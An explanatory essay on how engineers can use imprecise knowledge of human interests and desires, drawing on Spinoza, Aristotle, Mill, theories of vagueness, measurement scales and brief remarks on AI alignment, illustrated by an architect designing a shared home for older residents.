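# Using Imprecise Knowledge of Human Interests and Striving in Engineering

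## What interests, desires and striving are, and three ways in which they are imprecise

Engineers and designers may be asked for a comfortable cabin, a safe junction or a home that suits its residents. Each requirement depends on some inexact idea of what people want or what is good for them. Philosophers have disputed the meaning of desire and of a good life since antiquity, and no instrument measures either, yet people still design cabins, junctions and homes. Whether such knowledge can guide engineering is a question for philosophy and the theory of measurement, and the history of engineering offers much evidence on it.

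A housing charity might ask an architect to design a shared home for twelve older people, specifying the plot, the budget and that the building must serve its residents' interests. The last condition is harder to work with than the other two because the word "interests" alone does not settle what counts as an interest, how much a wider corridor would serve one, or whether a quieter building and a more sociable one would both do so.

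### Four words that come apart

An *interest* is whatever makes a person's life go better for her, whether or not she wants it. This is close to what philosophers call well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is ultimately good for a person, not just good as a means to something else. A *desire* is a state of wanting something, and it can be mistaken, weak or in conflict with the person's other desires. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows by choosing or states in words. *Striving* is a lasting effort to reach an end or to keep oneself going.

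Two of the future residents (both invented) show why the architect needs all four. Ana takes opioid tablets that she no longer needs for pain and that have already caused two bad falls. Her strong desire for them conflicts with her interest. Her preferences depend on when and how one assesses them, since at night she chooses the tablet over going without, and at breakfast she says she would rather be rid of them. She has also made the effort to keep weekly appointments at a clinic for three years, despite the many nights when she chose the tablet.

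Ruth is the opposite case. She loved gardening, but after ten years of using a wheelchair in flats where steps kept her from the garden, she says she doesn't care for gardens. She may well be telling the truth, since people often stop wanting what they cannot get (economists and philosophers call these adaptive preferences). Her desire may have gone while the interest remains. An architect who designs only for what the residents want will leave out the ramp, and Ruth will not complain.

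Distinguishing interests from desires favors some theories of well-being over others. Hedonists hold that a life goes well through pleasure, desire theorists that it goes well through getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A desire theorist can handle Ana's case by giving more weight to her wish to stop than to her craving. Ruth's case is harder because she has no present desire for a garden, so the theorist has to appeal to what she would want if she had not spent ten years behind those steps. The claim that Ruth has an interest in the garden therefore needs some argument, although most people would probably accept it and build the ramp.

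Philosophers also disagree about what desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, feel its absence, find her mind returning to it and judge that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential to wanting. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes mere tics, since otherwise a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. But the theory still fails in some cases. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make her double-fault may serve that way because she believes it, without wanting to double-fault. Other theorists define desire by pleasure, by the appearance of goodness, by attention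 or by a role in learning, and each definition has cases it doesn't fit.

### Spinoza's geometry of appetite

In *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza made perhaps the boldest attempt to treat interests, desires and striving exactly. In the preface to Part III, he complains that most writers treat human beings as exceptions to nature, and says he will consider human actions and desires as though they were lines, planes and solids.

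Spinoza begins his account of striving with the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He regards this as self-evident, because a thing's definition affirms what the thing is and contains nothing that would take it away (Proposition 4). Two things that could destroy each other therefore cannot exist together in the same object (Proposition 5). From this he concludes that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persist in its being (Proposition 6). This striving, in Latin *conatus*, is the thing's actual essence (Proposition 7) and has no built-in time limit (Proposition 8). The human mind also strives in this way, whether its ideas are clear or confused, and is conscious of doing so (Proposition 9). Spinoza defines appetite as the striving of mind and body together, and desire as appetite together with consciousness of it. Philosophers still disagree about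 his further claim that people judge things good because they want them, rather than wanting them because they judge them good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out a gap in the step to Proposition 6: a thing that does not strive to destroy itself might still strive for something other than its own survival. One repair is to read "persisting" as a kind of inertia, so that a thing stays in its present state unless something outside disturbs it. This makes the proof seem stronger, but it fits Spinoza's psychology less well, since his human beings try to know more and to live with greater power, which means changing their state. A home designed around inertia would protect whatever routine a resident arrives with, while one designed around striving for greater power would give her room to take up something new.

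Ana's case is less of a problem for Spinoza than his reversal suggests. He would say that she calls the tablets good because she wants them, but he also measures good by whether a change raises or lowers a person's power to act, whatever that person calls it. Two bad falls lower Ana's power to act, so her desire and her interest can still differ in his system.

Part III of Spinoza's Ethics has the form of geometry, with definitions, propositions and proofs. It also has an order, since Spinoza treats pleasure as a passage to greater perfection and pain as a passage to less. He adds that a person's desires often conflict, so that she is "drawn in different directions". But he offers no unit in which one desire is twice another, and no axes against which to measure the directions. Near the end he passes over the mixed emotions, many of which have no names, and says this shows that it is "sufficient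 for practical purposes to have merely a general knowledge of ...". This argument is weak, since missing names show only that people have managed without them, but the claim is more interesting as a conjecture about practice.

### No boundary, no unit, no axes

Wants and interests are imprecise in three separate ways. A line segment on a drawing has two ends, a length in millimetres and a direction relative to the edges of the sheet, and wants and interests are less definite in each respect.

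The first kind of imprecision is the lack of a sharp boundary. Suppose Ruth wants to live near the shops. A hundred metres is near and five kilometres isn't, but there may be no right answer for 450 metres. The word "want" is vague in the same way. Some philosophers hold that a person desires something when she shows *enough* of the typical features of desire, rather than one essential feature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "enough" is often a somewhat vague condition. A resident who would accept tea if offered and mildly enjoy it, but who never thinks of tea or gets up to make any, may neither clearly want tea nor clearly not want it.

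Desire also lacks a defined unit. A resident may be certain that she wants the sunny room much more than the large one, but unable to tell an architect how many times as much. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman, 2025) gives a reason to think that this is more than reluctance to give a number. A desire can be strong in how intensely it feels, how highly the person values its object, how much it moves her to act, how long it survives discouragement and how often it comes back. It can be strong in some of these ways and weak in others. A psychiatrist attracted to a patient may feel that attraction more intensely than her wish to do right, although the wish is the stronger of the two. Somebody who longs for a war to end, but believes that nothing she does will help, may think of it every day and do nothing. Addicted people can typically resist any single craving, and Burdman argues that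 the difficulty lies largely in how often cravings return. In his view, none of these dimensions is privileged except for some practical purpose, and the list may not be complete. Anyone defining a unit of desire would first have to choose which dimension it measures.

Decision theorists reply that if a minimally rational person has enough preferences between pairs of options, a theorist can derive from them how strongly she prefers each option to the others. This result is valid and important, but the theorist chooses the size of the unit, much as the makers of thermometers chose the size of a degree, and what the numbers mean depends on the type of scale. The derivation also requires orderly preferences, which Ana does not have, and it does not relate a unit for Ana to a unit for Ruth.

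The third lack is of a generally agreed list of the ways in which what people want can vary. People constantly speak of the direction of a want, but doing so requires such a list. A resident who says she wants some peace might mean less noise, fewer visitors, an end to the quarrel with her sister or a door that locks, and she may not have sorted these out herself. Even wanting tea is less definite than it looks, since Nora could fairly say she hasn't got what she wanted if the tea is stale or contains arsenic.

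Even if people agreed on a list of interests, the list would not determine the direction of a want. Suppose the architect draws two axes, hours of quiet a day and visits a week, and a resident wants one more of each. Her want is then an arrow at 45 degrees. If the architect counts visits by the month instead, one more visit a week becomes about 4.3 more a month, and the same want points 77 degrees away from the quiet axis. Until somebody settles how much quiet is worth a visit, the angle depends on the units chosen, and so does any claim that two residents' wants point in nearly the same direction.

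Fixing one of these kinds of imprecision does not fix the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of height, which has a unit, though there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. The finishing order of a race is exact but has no unit, because the runner-up may finish a second or a minute behind the winner.

### The heap, and what a sharpening is

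Strictly, vagueness is only the first lack, the existence of borderline cases that no further fact would settle. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs that separates the two groups.

That leads to a paradox, which Mahtani (2018) illustrates in *Vagueness* with a heap of sand. A million grains, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, then taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. If H(n) means "n grains make a heap", the premises are H(1,000,000) and, for every n above 1, if H(n) then H(n − 1). Applying the second premise 999,999 times gives H(1), that a single grain is a heap. The architect can make the same argument about distance. A hundred metres from the shops is near, and one more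 metre never makes the difference, so five kilometres is near.

Philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Defenders of the epistemic theory hold that there is an exact last grain, or last metre, but that nobody can know where it lies. Degree theorists hold that "this is near" can be partly true, and that each extra metre makes it slightly less true. Supervaluationists work with *sharpenings*, which are acceptable ways of making a vague concept exact. A sharpening must preserve the clear cases, so "near" could mean within 300, 400 or 500 metres, but not within five kilometres. It also cannot count 400 metres as near while excluding 300. A sentence is true if it holds on every acceptable sharpening, false if it fails on every one, and neither if it holds on only some. The second premise of the heap argument is therefore false, since each sharpening has a cut-off somewhere. An odd consequence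 is that it is true that some metre is the last near one, even though this is not true of any particular metre.

The architect can use a set of sharpenings without taking a side in this dispute. It lets her write down what she knows about "near" without claiming to know more, and check whether a choice is acceptable under every sharpening.

She does need to distinguish vagueness from similar problems that have different solutions, such as ambiguity. If the charity's brief asks for "a home with light furniture", "light" may refer to weight or to colour, and the charity's manager can say which she meant. But if asked whether "near" meant 400 metres or 410, she will most likely say that she had no figure in mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, in which one expression is related to many more precise meanings. That is a reasonable way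 to describe a set of sharpenings, but asking the manager which one she meant would probably not settle the matter. Desire may be both vague and ambiguous. *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?*, an undated philosophy paper, argues in its abstract that the concept at the centre of the leading view of desire is deeply ambiguous. If that is right, some disputes about wanting are between people talking about different things.

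Ignorance is different because inquiry can usually remove it. The architect may not know whether Ruth can reach a shelf at 1.4 metres, but Ruth can try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes relative borderline cases, which are doubtful only by a given means of settling them, from absolute ones, which no means can settle. A floor that looks neither clearly level nor clearly sloping is a relative case, because a spirit level can settle it. The maximum height of a short man is an absolute case. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, even absolute cases are a matter of ignorance, though no inquiry can remove it. Whether that theory is right makes little difference to someone designing a building, because no survey will find the boundary either way.

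Finally, a measurement error is a difference between a reading and a definite quantity. If a sound meter's readings scatter by two decibels, more readings or a better meter will help. It is harder to tell when a reading of a desire is wrong. Burdman cites an experiment in which smokers reported stronger craving when they believed they would soon be able to smoke, and he takes the change to reflect something other than the strength of the desire. But he also counts felt intensity as a dimension of strength, and the reports may have been accurate on that dimension. We therefore need to specify what the reports are meant to measure before we can call them wrong.

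### What an engineer needs from a concept

To design for an interest, the architect needs a *requirement*, which is a testable condition that the design must meet. For example, she might replace "residents sleep well" with "the noise in every bedroom at night, with the windows shut, stays below 30 decibels". The requirement is more precise than the interest behind it, and someone chose the 30-decibel limit.

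The engineer also needs a *tolerance*, the range of values within which a design still counts as acceptable. No carpenter can make an opening exactly 900 millimetres wide, so the drawing allows perhaps five millimetres either way. These limits are exact, and an opening of 894 millimetres falls outside them. A tolerance addresses a problem related to vagueness but different from it. It deals with how real openings vary around a figure that somebody has already chosen, whereas vagueness affects the choice of the figure. "Wide enough for a wheelchair to pass comfortably" might reasonably mean 850 millimetres, or 900, or 950, and whoever writes one of these on the drawing has picked a sharpening of that phrase.

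She also needs a way to choose between designs that pass. Suppose two plans meet every requirement, but one is quieter and the other has a kitchen where people will run into each other. A ranking would help her choose, whereas more precise tests wouldn't, because both plans pass them. Ranking the plans doesn't require a unit of measurement, since Ruth can prefer the second without being able to say by how much.

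Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with what people value, have faced the same demand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls terms like "human values" "notoriously imprecise" and describes the dominant response, which is to define values as preferences and represent them with a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to options people prefer more. This is very convenient for engineers, who can use the numbers both to test a design and to choose between designs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single number ignores the possibility that some values may have no common measure. The architect has a plainer reason for caution. If she treated her residents' present choices as the whole of their interests, she would design a home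 that always kept Ana's tablets within reach and left Ruth's garden at the bottom of the steps.

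## Whether inexact knowledge of people can support engineering at all

If knowledge of people is too inexact to use in engineering, it would be sensible for the architect to ask the charity, before drawing anything, to delete the condition that the home must serve its residents' interests. That would leave the plot and the budget, which a surveyor and an accountant could check, and nobody would need to argue about Ruth's garden.

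But deleting the condition would not keep inexact knowledge out of the design. The architect would still have to choose the width of the corridors and the thickness of the bedroom walls, either with some picture of the residents in mind or by copying a building whose architect had one. Goldman (2004), in *Why we need a philosophy of engineering*, argues that all engineering is like this, because value judgements from outside the engineers' expertise define both the problem and what counts as a solution. Engineers receive these judgements as specifications of size, weight, cost or time to market, which often look arbitrary to them. Goldman seems right that such judgements enter every design, but they may be bad judgements, or concern the wrong person, since the client here is the charity and it is Ruth who will live behind the wall.

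The remaining dispute is whether an architect who deliberately uses rough knowledge of people can expect to design a better building than one who uses it without examining it.

### Precision for the subject and precision for the job

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that readers should not expect the same precision in every discussion, just as they should not expect it in every product of the crafts. He observes that opinions about just actions vary so much that justice can seem a mere convention, and that even good things do harm, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others. Because premises about such matters hold only for the most part, he accepts conclusions that also hold only for the most part. He thinks it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept a merely plausible argument from a mathematician.

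Applied to the architect, the argument is:

- What is good for people allows only rough knowledge, true for the most part.
- Nobody should demand more precision than a subject allows.
- So the architect's knowledge of her residents is not defective for being rough.

Both premises seem right, but the conclusion is weaker than she needs, because a subject may allow less precision than a job requires. An astrologer could defend a horoscope with the same argument, and a bridge is no safer just because nobody could have estimated its load more accurately.

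Later in the same book, Aristotle adds that precision should also suit the inquiry. In his example, a carpenter and a geometer both study the right angle, but the carpenter only as far as his work requires. The architect can likewise compare the precision she can get with the precision a decision needs. She can decide on a ramp if she knows only that getting into the garden would probably be good for Ruth. But deciding whether to take four square metres from the kitchen for thicker bedroom walls requires knowing how much company is worth giving up for how much quiet, and perhaps nobody can know that.

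A conclusion that depends on several rough premises can be much less reliable than any of them, so Aristotle's "no better" understates the problem a little. Suppose a plan suits a resident only if five assumptions about her are all true, and each is true of nine people in ten. If the exceptions are unrelated, the plan suits only about 59 people in a hundred (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A designer who works from rough knowledge should therefore prefer arguments that rest on few assumptions.

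### Tides, weather and twelve residents

How precisely behaviour can be predicted depends on what causes it. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, explains this by comparing three sciences. Astronomers can account for the small disturbances in a planet's path as well as the large forces on it, so their predictions are exact. The weather follows laws just as strictly, but in Mill's day nobody could collect enough data to predict it. The tides fall in between. They are caused mostly by the pull of the sun and moon, and anyone who understands that pull can predict the tide even on an unknown coast. The wind and the shape of the sea bed will still make the water somewhat higher or lower, or earlier or later, than calculated.

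Mill thought the science of human nature could be like the science of tides. He argued that people can safely act on a prediction that accounts for the large causes, if they allow for the small ones. He added that many of the most important human responses depend mainly on circumstances and qualities that people share, and only slightly on individual history. General statements about those responses will therefore nearly always hold, even though nobody can predict how an individual will think and act throughout life.

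The claim about shared causes needs checking, because it is truer of some responses than of others. Difficulty with steps and a need for warmth seem to come mainly from causes that eighty-year-olds share, so they can be predicted approximately, as tides can. Predicting which residents will become friends seems more like predicting the weather, because friendship depends more on the particular people and circumstances.

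Mill himself distrusted generalisations that people had drawn from experience without knowing the causes. He says the old are cautious chiefly because they have met more dangers, so an old man who has met no more than the young will be just as careless. Maxims drawn from Englishmen often fail for Frenchmen, and Mill expected the supposed differences between men and women to disappear or change completely once both had equal freedom. Ruth's case shows why this matters to a designer. A survey of wheelchair users in flats with steps might find that few of them care for gardens. Even if accurate, the finding could be a bad guide to designing a home with a ramp, because the steps helped to cause the indifference and the architect is about to remove them.

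Mill thought approximate statements were good enough for politics, because what is only probable of one person is certain of a mass of people. Predictions about small groups are much less certain. Suppose each older person has a 70 per cent chance of preferring a room on the street to one on the garden, and their preferences are unrelated. In a town of 10,000 such people, the share who prefer the street has about a 97 per cent chance of being between 69 and 71 per cent. Among twelve residents, the number who prefer the street has about the same chance of being anywhere from five to eleven. If the residents all come from one village, their preferences are probably related, and even a much larger group from that village would not restore the certainty.

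This leads to the serious objection that a statement reliable about a crowd may be false of any one person in it, so someone who relies on such statements to design a home may fail the people who live there. The objection has less force for a road junction, whose designer needs to know how thousands of drivers behave and will never meet them. Even there, it matters who the exceptions are. If a tide table is ten minutes out, the error affects every boat in the harbour and may go the other way tomorrow, but a doorway that suits eleven residents out of twelve keeps out the same woman every day. However, an architect with only twelve residents can ask each of them, which a statesman cannot do.

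The economist Ludwig von Mises doubted that generalisations about what people want could ever resemble physical measurements. In *Money, Method, and the Market Process*, a collection of his essays, he imagines that the supply of potatoes in Atlantis rose by 10 per cent in the 1920s and that the price then fell by 8 per cent. Mises regards these figures as history that implies nothing about another country or decade, because people value the same things differently and a single person's valuations change with her conditions. He seems right that human wants have no constants like the density of lead. But the architect only needs a figure that holds for her residents for as long as the handrail lasts, and for some purposes people do react alike, as when a high step stops nearly everyone in a wheelchair.

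The architect also controls some of the causes, which a forecaster usually doesn't. Mill remarks that people can have great power over events they cannot predict, as long as they know which means tend to produce an effect and which tend to frustrate it. A kitchen that everyone walks through tends to get people talking, and the architect can build one without predicting who will talk to whom. But she usually knows only the direction of a tendency, not its size. The same kitchen also tends to keep people awake, and she may not know which effect is larger.

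### Engineering as an inexact science

The difference in exactness between engineering and knowledge of people is easy to exaggerate. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) place engineering and medicine among the inexact sciences, along with most of the social sciences. People reasonably rely on engineers and doctors, so inexactness alone is not a good reason to refuse to rely on what somebody knows.

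This is a good argument, but "inexact" covers two different problems. A bridge engineer may not know how far the ground will settle, but she knows what it means for the bridge to stand. The architect may be unsure what it would mean for Ruth's life to go well. Medicine is a closer parallel because health has borderline cases and no agreed unit, yet doctors have still learned to set bones and treat infections.

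Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher also argue that prediction in an inexact science need not work like explanation. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1962) describes the covering-law model, in which we explain or predict an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. (Hempel also allowed inductive explanation and prediction.) For example, we can explain why a pipe burst by pointing out that water expands when it freezes, that the pipe was full and that the night was very cold. The same deduction, made the evening before, would have been a prediction. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher accept that explanation and prediction share a structure in the exact sciences but deny that they do in the inexact ones.

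A care home offers plausible examples of the difference between prediction and explanation. A warden with twenty years' experience may correctly predict that nobody will sit in a lounge at the far end of a corridor, without knowing any law that implies this. After the lounge has stood empty for a year, there may be a good explanation, such as a quarrel between two residents, that nobody could have used to predict that it would be empty.

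If predictions don't have to be deduced from laws, designers can use other methods. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher recommend the systematic use of expert judgement, and pseudo-experiments such as simulation and gaming, in which people act out a situation. The architect could tape the plan of the kitchen to the floor of a hall and ask three people in wheelchairs to make lunch in it. Both men also helped start the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, see how the others answered, and revise their answers.

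Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, attribute to Helmer-Hirschberg (whom they call Helmer) the stronger thesis that forecasters can treat the quasi-laws of social science like the laws of physics. That is risky because, as Mill argued, a regularity in human behaviour may stop holding when somebody changes its cause. Aligica and Herritt also stress the importance he gave to local and tacit knowledge, which an expert can use without being able to put it fully into words. Such knowledge seems more useful to a designer, but it needs to be checked. The warden finds out every day whether the lounge is empty, while an architect who never goes back to her buildings can repeat a mistake for thirty years. Even the warden mostly learns what residents do, and it is harder to tell from watching them whether they are better off.

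### Errors without known limits

Physical engineering still has an advantage. A carpenter working to a tolerance of five millimetres knows how far off he may be, but nobody can give such a figure for "comfortable" or "lonely". If engineers can safely use inexact knowledge only when they know how large its error may be, they can't safely use these concepts.

Radebaugh (2007), in *The Devil is in the Details*, gives reasons to doubt that engineers know their own errors so well. He finds uncertainty in all eight parts of engineering work he examines, including data, materials, software and human users. Designers of a car body that differs radically from earlier ones may not know where to put the gauges for a crash test. Engineers who test a part until it fails learn its limit, but if it doesn't fail, they often stop because of the budget or the deadline. Even Mises, who stressed the difference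 between atoms and both people and potatoes, conceded in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that physical measurement is always approximate.

Radebaugh gives no figures, so his survey doesn't show that these errors are as large or as obscure as errors about what people want. But it makes it hard to insist that engineers know the limits of every error before they proceed.

Sometimes the engineer doesn't need to know the size of the error. If every acceptable sharpening of "wide enough for a wheelchair" sets the minimum width between 850 and 950 millimetres, an opening of 950 satisfies all of them. The engineer can use the range of sharpenings as an error limit, though the wider opening takes up more of the wall. This doesn't help when a mistake in either direction does harm, as with the temperature of a shared sitting room, and few budgets would cover the most generous reading of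 every requirement.

The gap between a requirement and the interest behind it is harder to close. A sound meter may be accurate to two decibels, but a woman in a bedroom that stays below 30 decibels may still lie awake with worry. The architect doesn't know how often that will happen, and a better meter won't help her find out. Aircraft designers face a similar gap when they put figures on a pilot's feeling that a plane handles well. The objection is right on this point, and the obvious remedy is to study the people as well as the measurements.

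### A next step without an exact goal

A designer may be able to improve people's lives without knowing what the best life for them would be. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar argument about his own goals in an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He knows he is against Alzheimer's disease and human extinction, but doubts that anyone, himself included, can say exactly what they are for. Human values came out of a long history full of coincidences, so he would be surprised if they had a short description.

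In one of Soares's examples, an old friend eats a sandwich that unexpectedly leaves the friend wanting only to stare at a white wall. Soares would press a button to restore the friend, out of loyalty to the person and their shared history, although Soares can't state the principle behind this. He still thinks he can work out what to do next without an exact description of his goals, though he allows that he may need one later.

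Soares argues that a person choosing a step needs only to compare the steps open to her, so a rough goal is enough when one of them is plainly better. He thinks the world is in bad enough shape for such steps to exist. An example from navigation shows why this works and why he was right to qualify it. Suppose a walker knows only that her destination lies somewhere in a circle with a radius of one kilometre. If she heads for the centre from ten kilometres away, her direction is wrong by at most about six degrees. From two kilometres away it may be wrong by 30 degrees, and once she is inside the circle she may be walking directly away from her destination.

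Inexact knowledge of residents' interests is enough to guide the early improvements to a bad building. On any reasonable view of those interests, residents are better off without damp walls or a loose stair carpet. Choosing between a quiet plan and a sociable one requires more exact knowledge.

There is no agreed way to measure distances between interests, so the architect cannot measure her angle, but she doesn't always need to. Changing the units for quiet and company changes the angle of a want but cannot turn a gain into a loss. If one plan gives the residents more quiet and more visits than another, it is better in both respects whatever the units. That plan may still be worse in some respect she left out, such as privacy. Soares can also change course next year, whereas the architect's foundations may be in place for sixty years.

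### What a machine needs to be told

A person who works from a rough goal can fill in the gaps as she goes. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a machine can do so unaided. People know without instruction that others don't like to be cold, hungry, insulted or left out, but he argues that a machine needs specific criteria for good and bad. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

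- To choose well for people, a machine needs specific criteria.
- The criteria that matter are too many, too dependent on context and too often unconscious for anyone to write them all down.
- So nobody can explicitly program a machine to choose well for people in general.

Heylighen uses an ordinary purchase to illustrate the trouble with writing criteria down. A buyer may care about sustainability, safety, beauty, price, reliability, bulk and much else. Even with a list of only 24 criteria, she would struggle to score a product for elegance, or to say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Adding up the scores may not work either, because the importance of one criterion can depend on another. In the worst case, somebody would have to judge every combination separately, and 24 criteria with only two grades each give 2²⁴ combinations, or nearly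 17 million.

Heylighen grants that numerical methods suit some economic and engineering decisions, where there are few options and criteria and people can estimate factors like cost, weight and energy use. He adds that the results are rarely better than an experienced person's intuition, but cites no comparison to support this.

His argument against a complete formula for what is good for people is convincing, but it doesn't show that an incomplete one is useless. He calculates that a chess player who examined every line of play would face about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. Yet chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades by giving positions approximate scores and searching only a tiny part of the possibilities. Programmers can correct those scores against the definite results of games, however, and a home has no comparably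 definite result.

A door also needs an exact width, so machines that choose are not alone in needing specific criteria. But the architect settles the width after talking to Ruth, and nothing is left to choose once the door is built. A heating controller makes a few choices, within a range that somebody has set. A program that assigned rooms to new residents would make many more, some in circumstances its designers had never considered. Heylighen's argument matters more when a machine has more to choose after its designers have finished. An approximate goal can also do more harm when the machine pursues it hard.

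Heylighen himself thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly escape the problem because they absorb human values from their training text. If so, a machine may still need criteria, but nobody would have to write them down. He seems too confident about this. As he says, a model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation, but that is better evidence of what people usually write than of how the model will act when given a task. He also accepts that developers still need to train models to refuse harmful requests, and that users may get around it.

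### Which decisions, and with what safeguards

None of this gives the architect a good reason to delete the condition from the brief. She still has to answer the narrower question of which decisions can rest on rough knowledge of people, and what safeguards those decisions need.

The architect can build the ramp on rough knowledge alone, since Ruth will probably benefit from it and can ignore it if she doesn't. The kitchen is less clear, because quiet and company conflict there. The architect might put up a partition that carries no load, so that the charity can move it after the residents have lived with it for a winter. Aristotle recommended a similar approach to studying the good, sketching it roughly first and filling in the details later, and he called time a good partner in such work.

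She can also test a plan against several guesses about the future. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), another RAND publication, describes using computational experiments to reason about very uncertain systems, and distinguishes this from using a model to predict how such systems will behave. The architect could do a simpler version on paper by working out how the home would function in ten years if two residents used wheelchairs, and if seven did. She might then choose a plan that works tolerably in both cases over one that would be perfect if four did.

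Ana's tablets are a harder case, because a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. Giving her a cabinet she cannot open would take away a decision about her own life, while leaving one always open beside her bed would disregard three years of effort at the clinic. With a lock, she could at least give the key to somebody else at breakfast, when she wants to stop. The architect knows enough about Ana to suggest the lock, but probably not enough to decide whether that person should give the key back at night.

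## What kind of number a human concept can bear

If the architect knew how much an hour of quiet and a visit were each worth to a resident, she could add up the worth of each plan and choose easily between the quiet one and the sociable one. She could get numbers simply by asking Ruth to score quiet and company from 1 to 10. It is less obvious what she can do with the scores, because any two numbers can be added, even when the sum is meaningless, as it is for the numbers of two bus routes.

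### What a unit does

A unit is a standard amount of a quantity, used to compare other amounts. A surveyor who reports that a corridor is 12 metres long means that twelve metre rods laid end to end would exactly span it. He relies on a few facts about length: one rod can match another exactly, two rods end to end are longer than either, and their order doesn't change the total. If he switches to feet, a 12-metre corridor measures 39.4 feet and a 6-metre corridor 19.7 feet, but the first is still twice as long as the second.

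A unit of desire may be possible even though nobody knows how to add two desires together, as we add two lengths by laying rods end to end. Temperatures can't be added this way either, and thermometers still work well. Mixing a litre of water at 20 degrees with another litre at 20 degrees gives two litres at 20 degrees, not at 40.

### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. It debated for seven years without agreeing. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to its cause meant nothing until someone explained what adding sensations would mean.

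The committee's test case was the sone scale of loudness. The American psychologist S. S. Stevens, who helped create the scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the real dispute was about the word "measurement". He proposed to use the word whenever somebody assigns numerals to things by a rule, and then to ask what kind of measurement it is. He distinguished four types of scale by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

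| Scale type | Example | Changes that lose nothing | A statement that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | room numbers used as labels | any exchange of labels | Ana and Ruth have different rooms |
| Ordinal | Ruth's ranking of the rooms | any change that keeps the order | Ruth prefers the sunny room to the large one |
| Interval | temperature in Celsius | multiplying by a positive number, then adding any number | the room warmed twice as much this morning as this afternoon |
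| Ratio | length of a corridor | multiplying by a positive number | this corridor is twice as long as that one |

A statement makes sense on a scale if no permitted change of the numbers can turn it from true to false. A sitting room at 20 °C isn't twice as warm as one at 10 °C, because a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 68 in one and 50 in the other. Converting to Fahrenheit doesn't change the ratios between differences. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice a rise from 20 to 25 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

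Averages need at least an interval scale. Suppose a resident tries each of two mock-up kitchens on three afternoons and marks it each time as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent, which the architect codes as 1 to 5. Kitchen A gets 2, 2 and 5, an average of 3. Kitchen B gets 3, 3 and 2, an average of about 2.7. But the resident's marks only have an order, and the codes 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 preserve it just as well. With those codes, A averages about 3.7 and B averages 4, so B now scores higher even though the resident's marks are the same. The median is safer, since it is "fair" for A and "good" for B with either set of codes.

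Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists commonly used were ordinal. Strictly, psychologists shouldn't have averaged those scores, but he saw no point in forbidding it, because averaging often gave useful results. He warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This is sensible advice for people who have some idea how unequal their steps are, but the architect can't tell that from Ruth's form.

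The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the four types as a guide to statistics. They say that people who design statistical software around the types have never dealt with criticisms as old as the typology. One difficulty is that the same numbers can be of different types for different questions. A postman uses room numbers only as labels, but if the builder numbered the rooms from the front door, Ruth can also use them to work out which room is farthest away.

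A concept can also move from one type of scale to another when somebody finds a new way to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* gives the example of hardness. Testing which minerals scratch which others gives only an order, while later methods such as the Vickers test, which presses a diamond into the material and measures the dent, put hardness on a ratio scale. Engineers who use the test have also made the word "hard" more exact. A want might one day get a unit in the same way, and people would then have to ask whether the unit still measured what they had meant by wanting.

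### Utility from gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an interval scale from a person's preferences. Their method requires her preferences between gambles as well as between guaranteed outcomes.

Suppose a new resident may get one of four rooms. She likes the sunny room best, then the large room, then the back room, and the room by the bins least. The architect gives the sunny room a utility of 100 and the room by the bins 0. The architect then offers the resident a choice between the large room for certain and a draw that gives her either the sunny room or the room by the bins. The resident takes the large room if the chance of the sunny room is very low, and the draw if it is very high. If she is indifferent when the chance is 70 per cent, the large room gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. If she is indifferent between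 the back room and the draw when the chance is 35 per cent, the back room gets 35.

The architect can check whether these numbers fit the resident's preferences. A draw with a 50 per cent chance of the large room, and otherwise the room by the bins, has a utility of 0.5 × 70 = 35. The back room has the same utility, so the resident should be indifferent between the two. If she clearly prefers one, the utilities don't describe her preferences.

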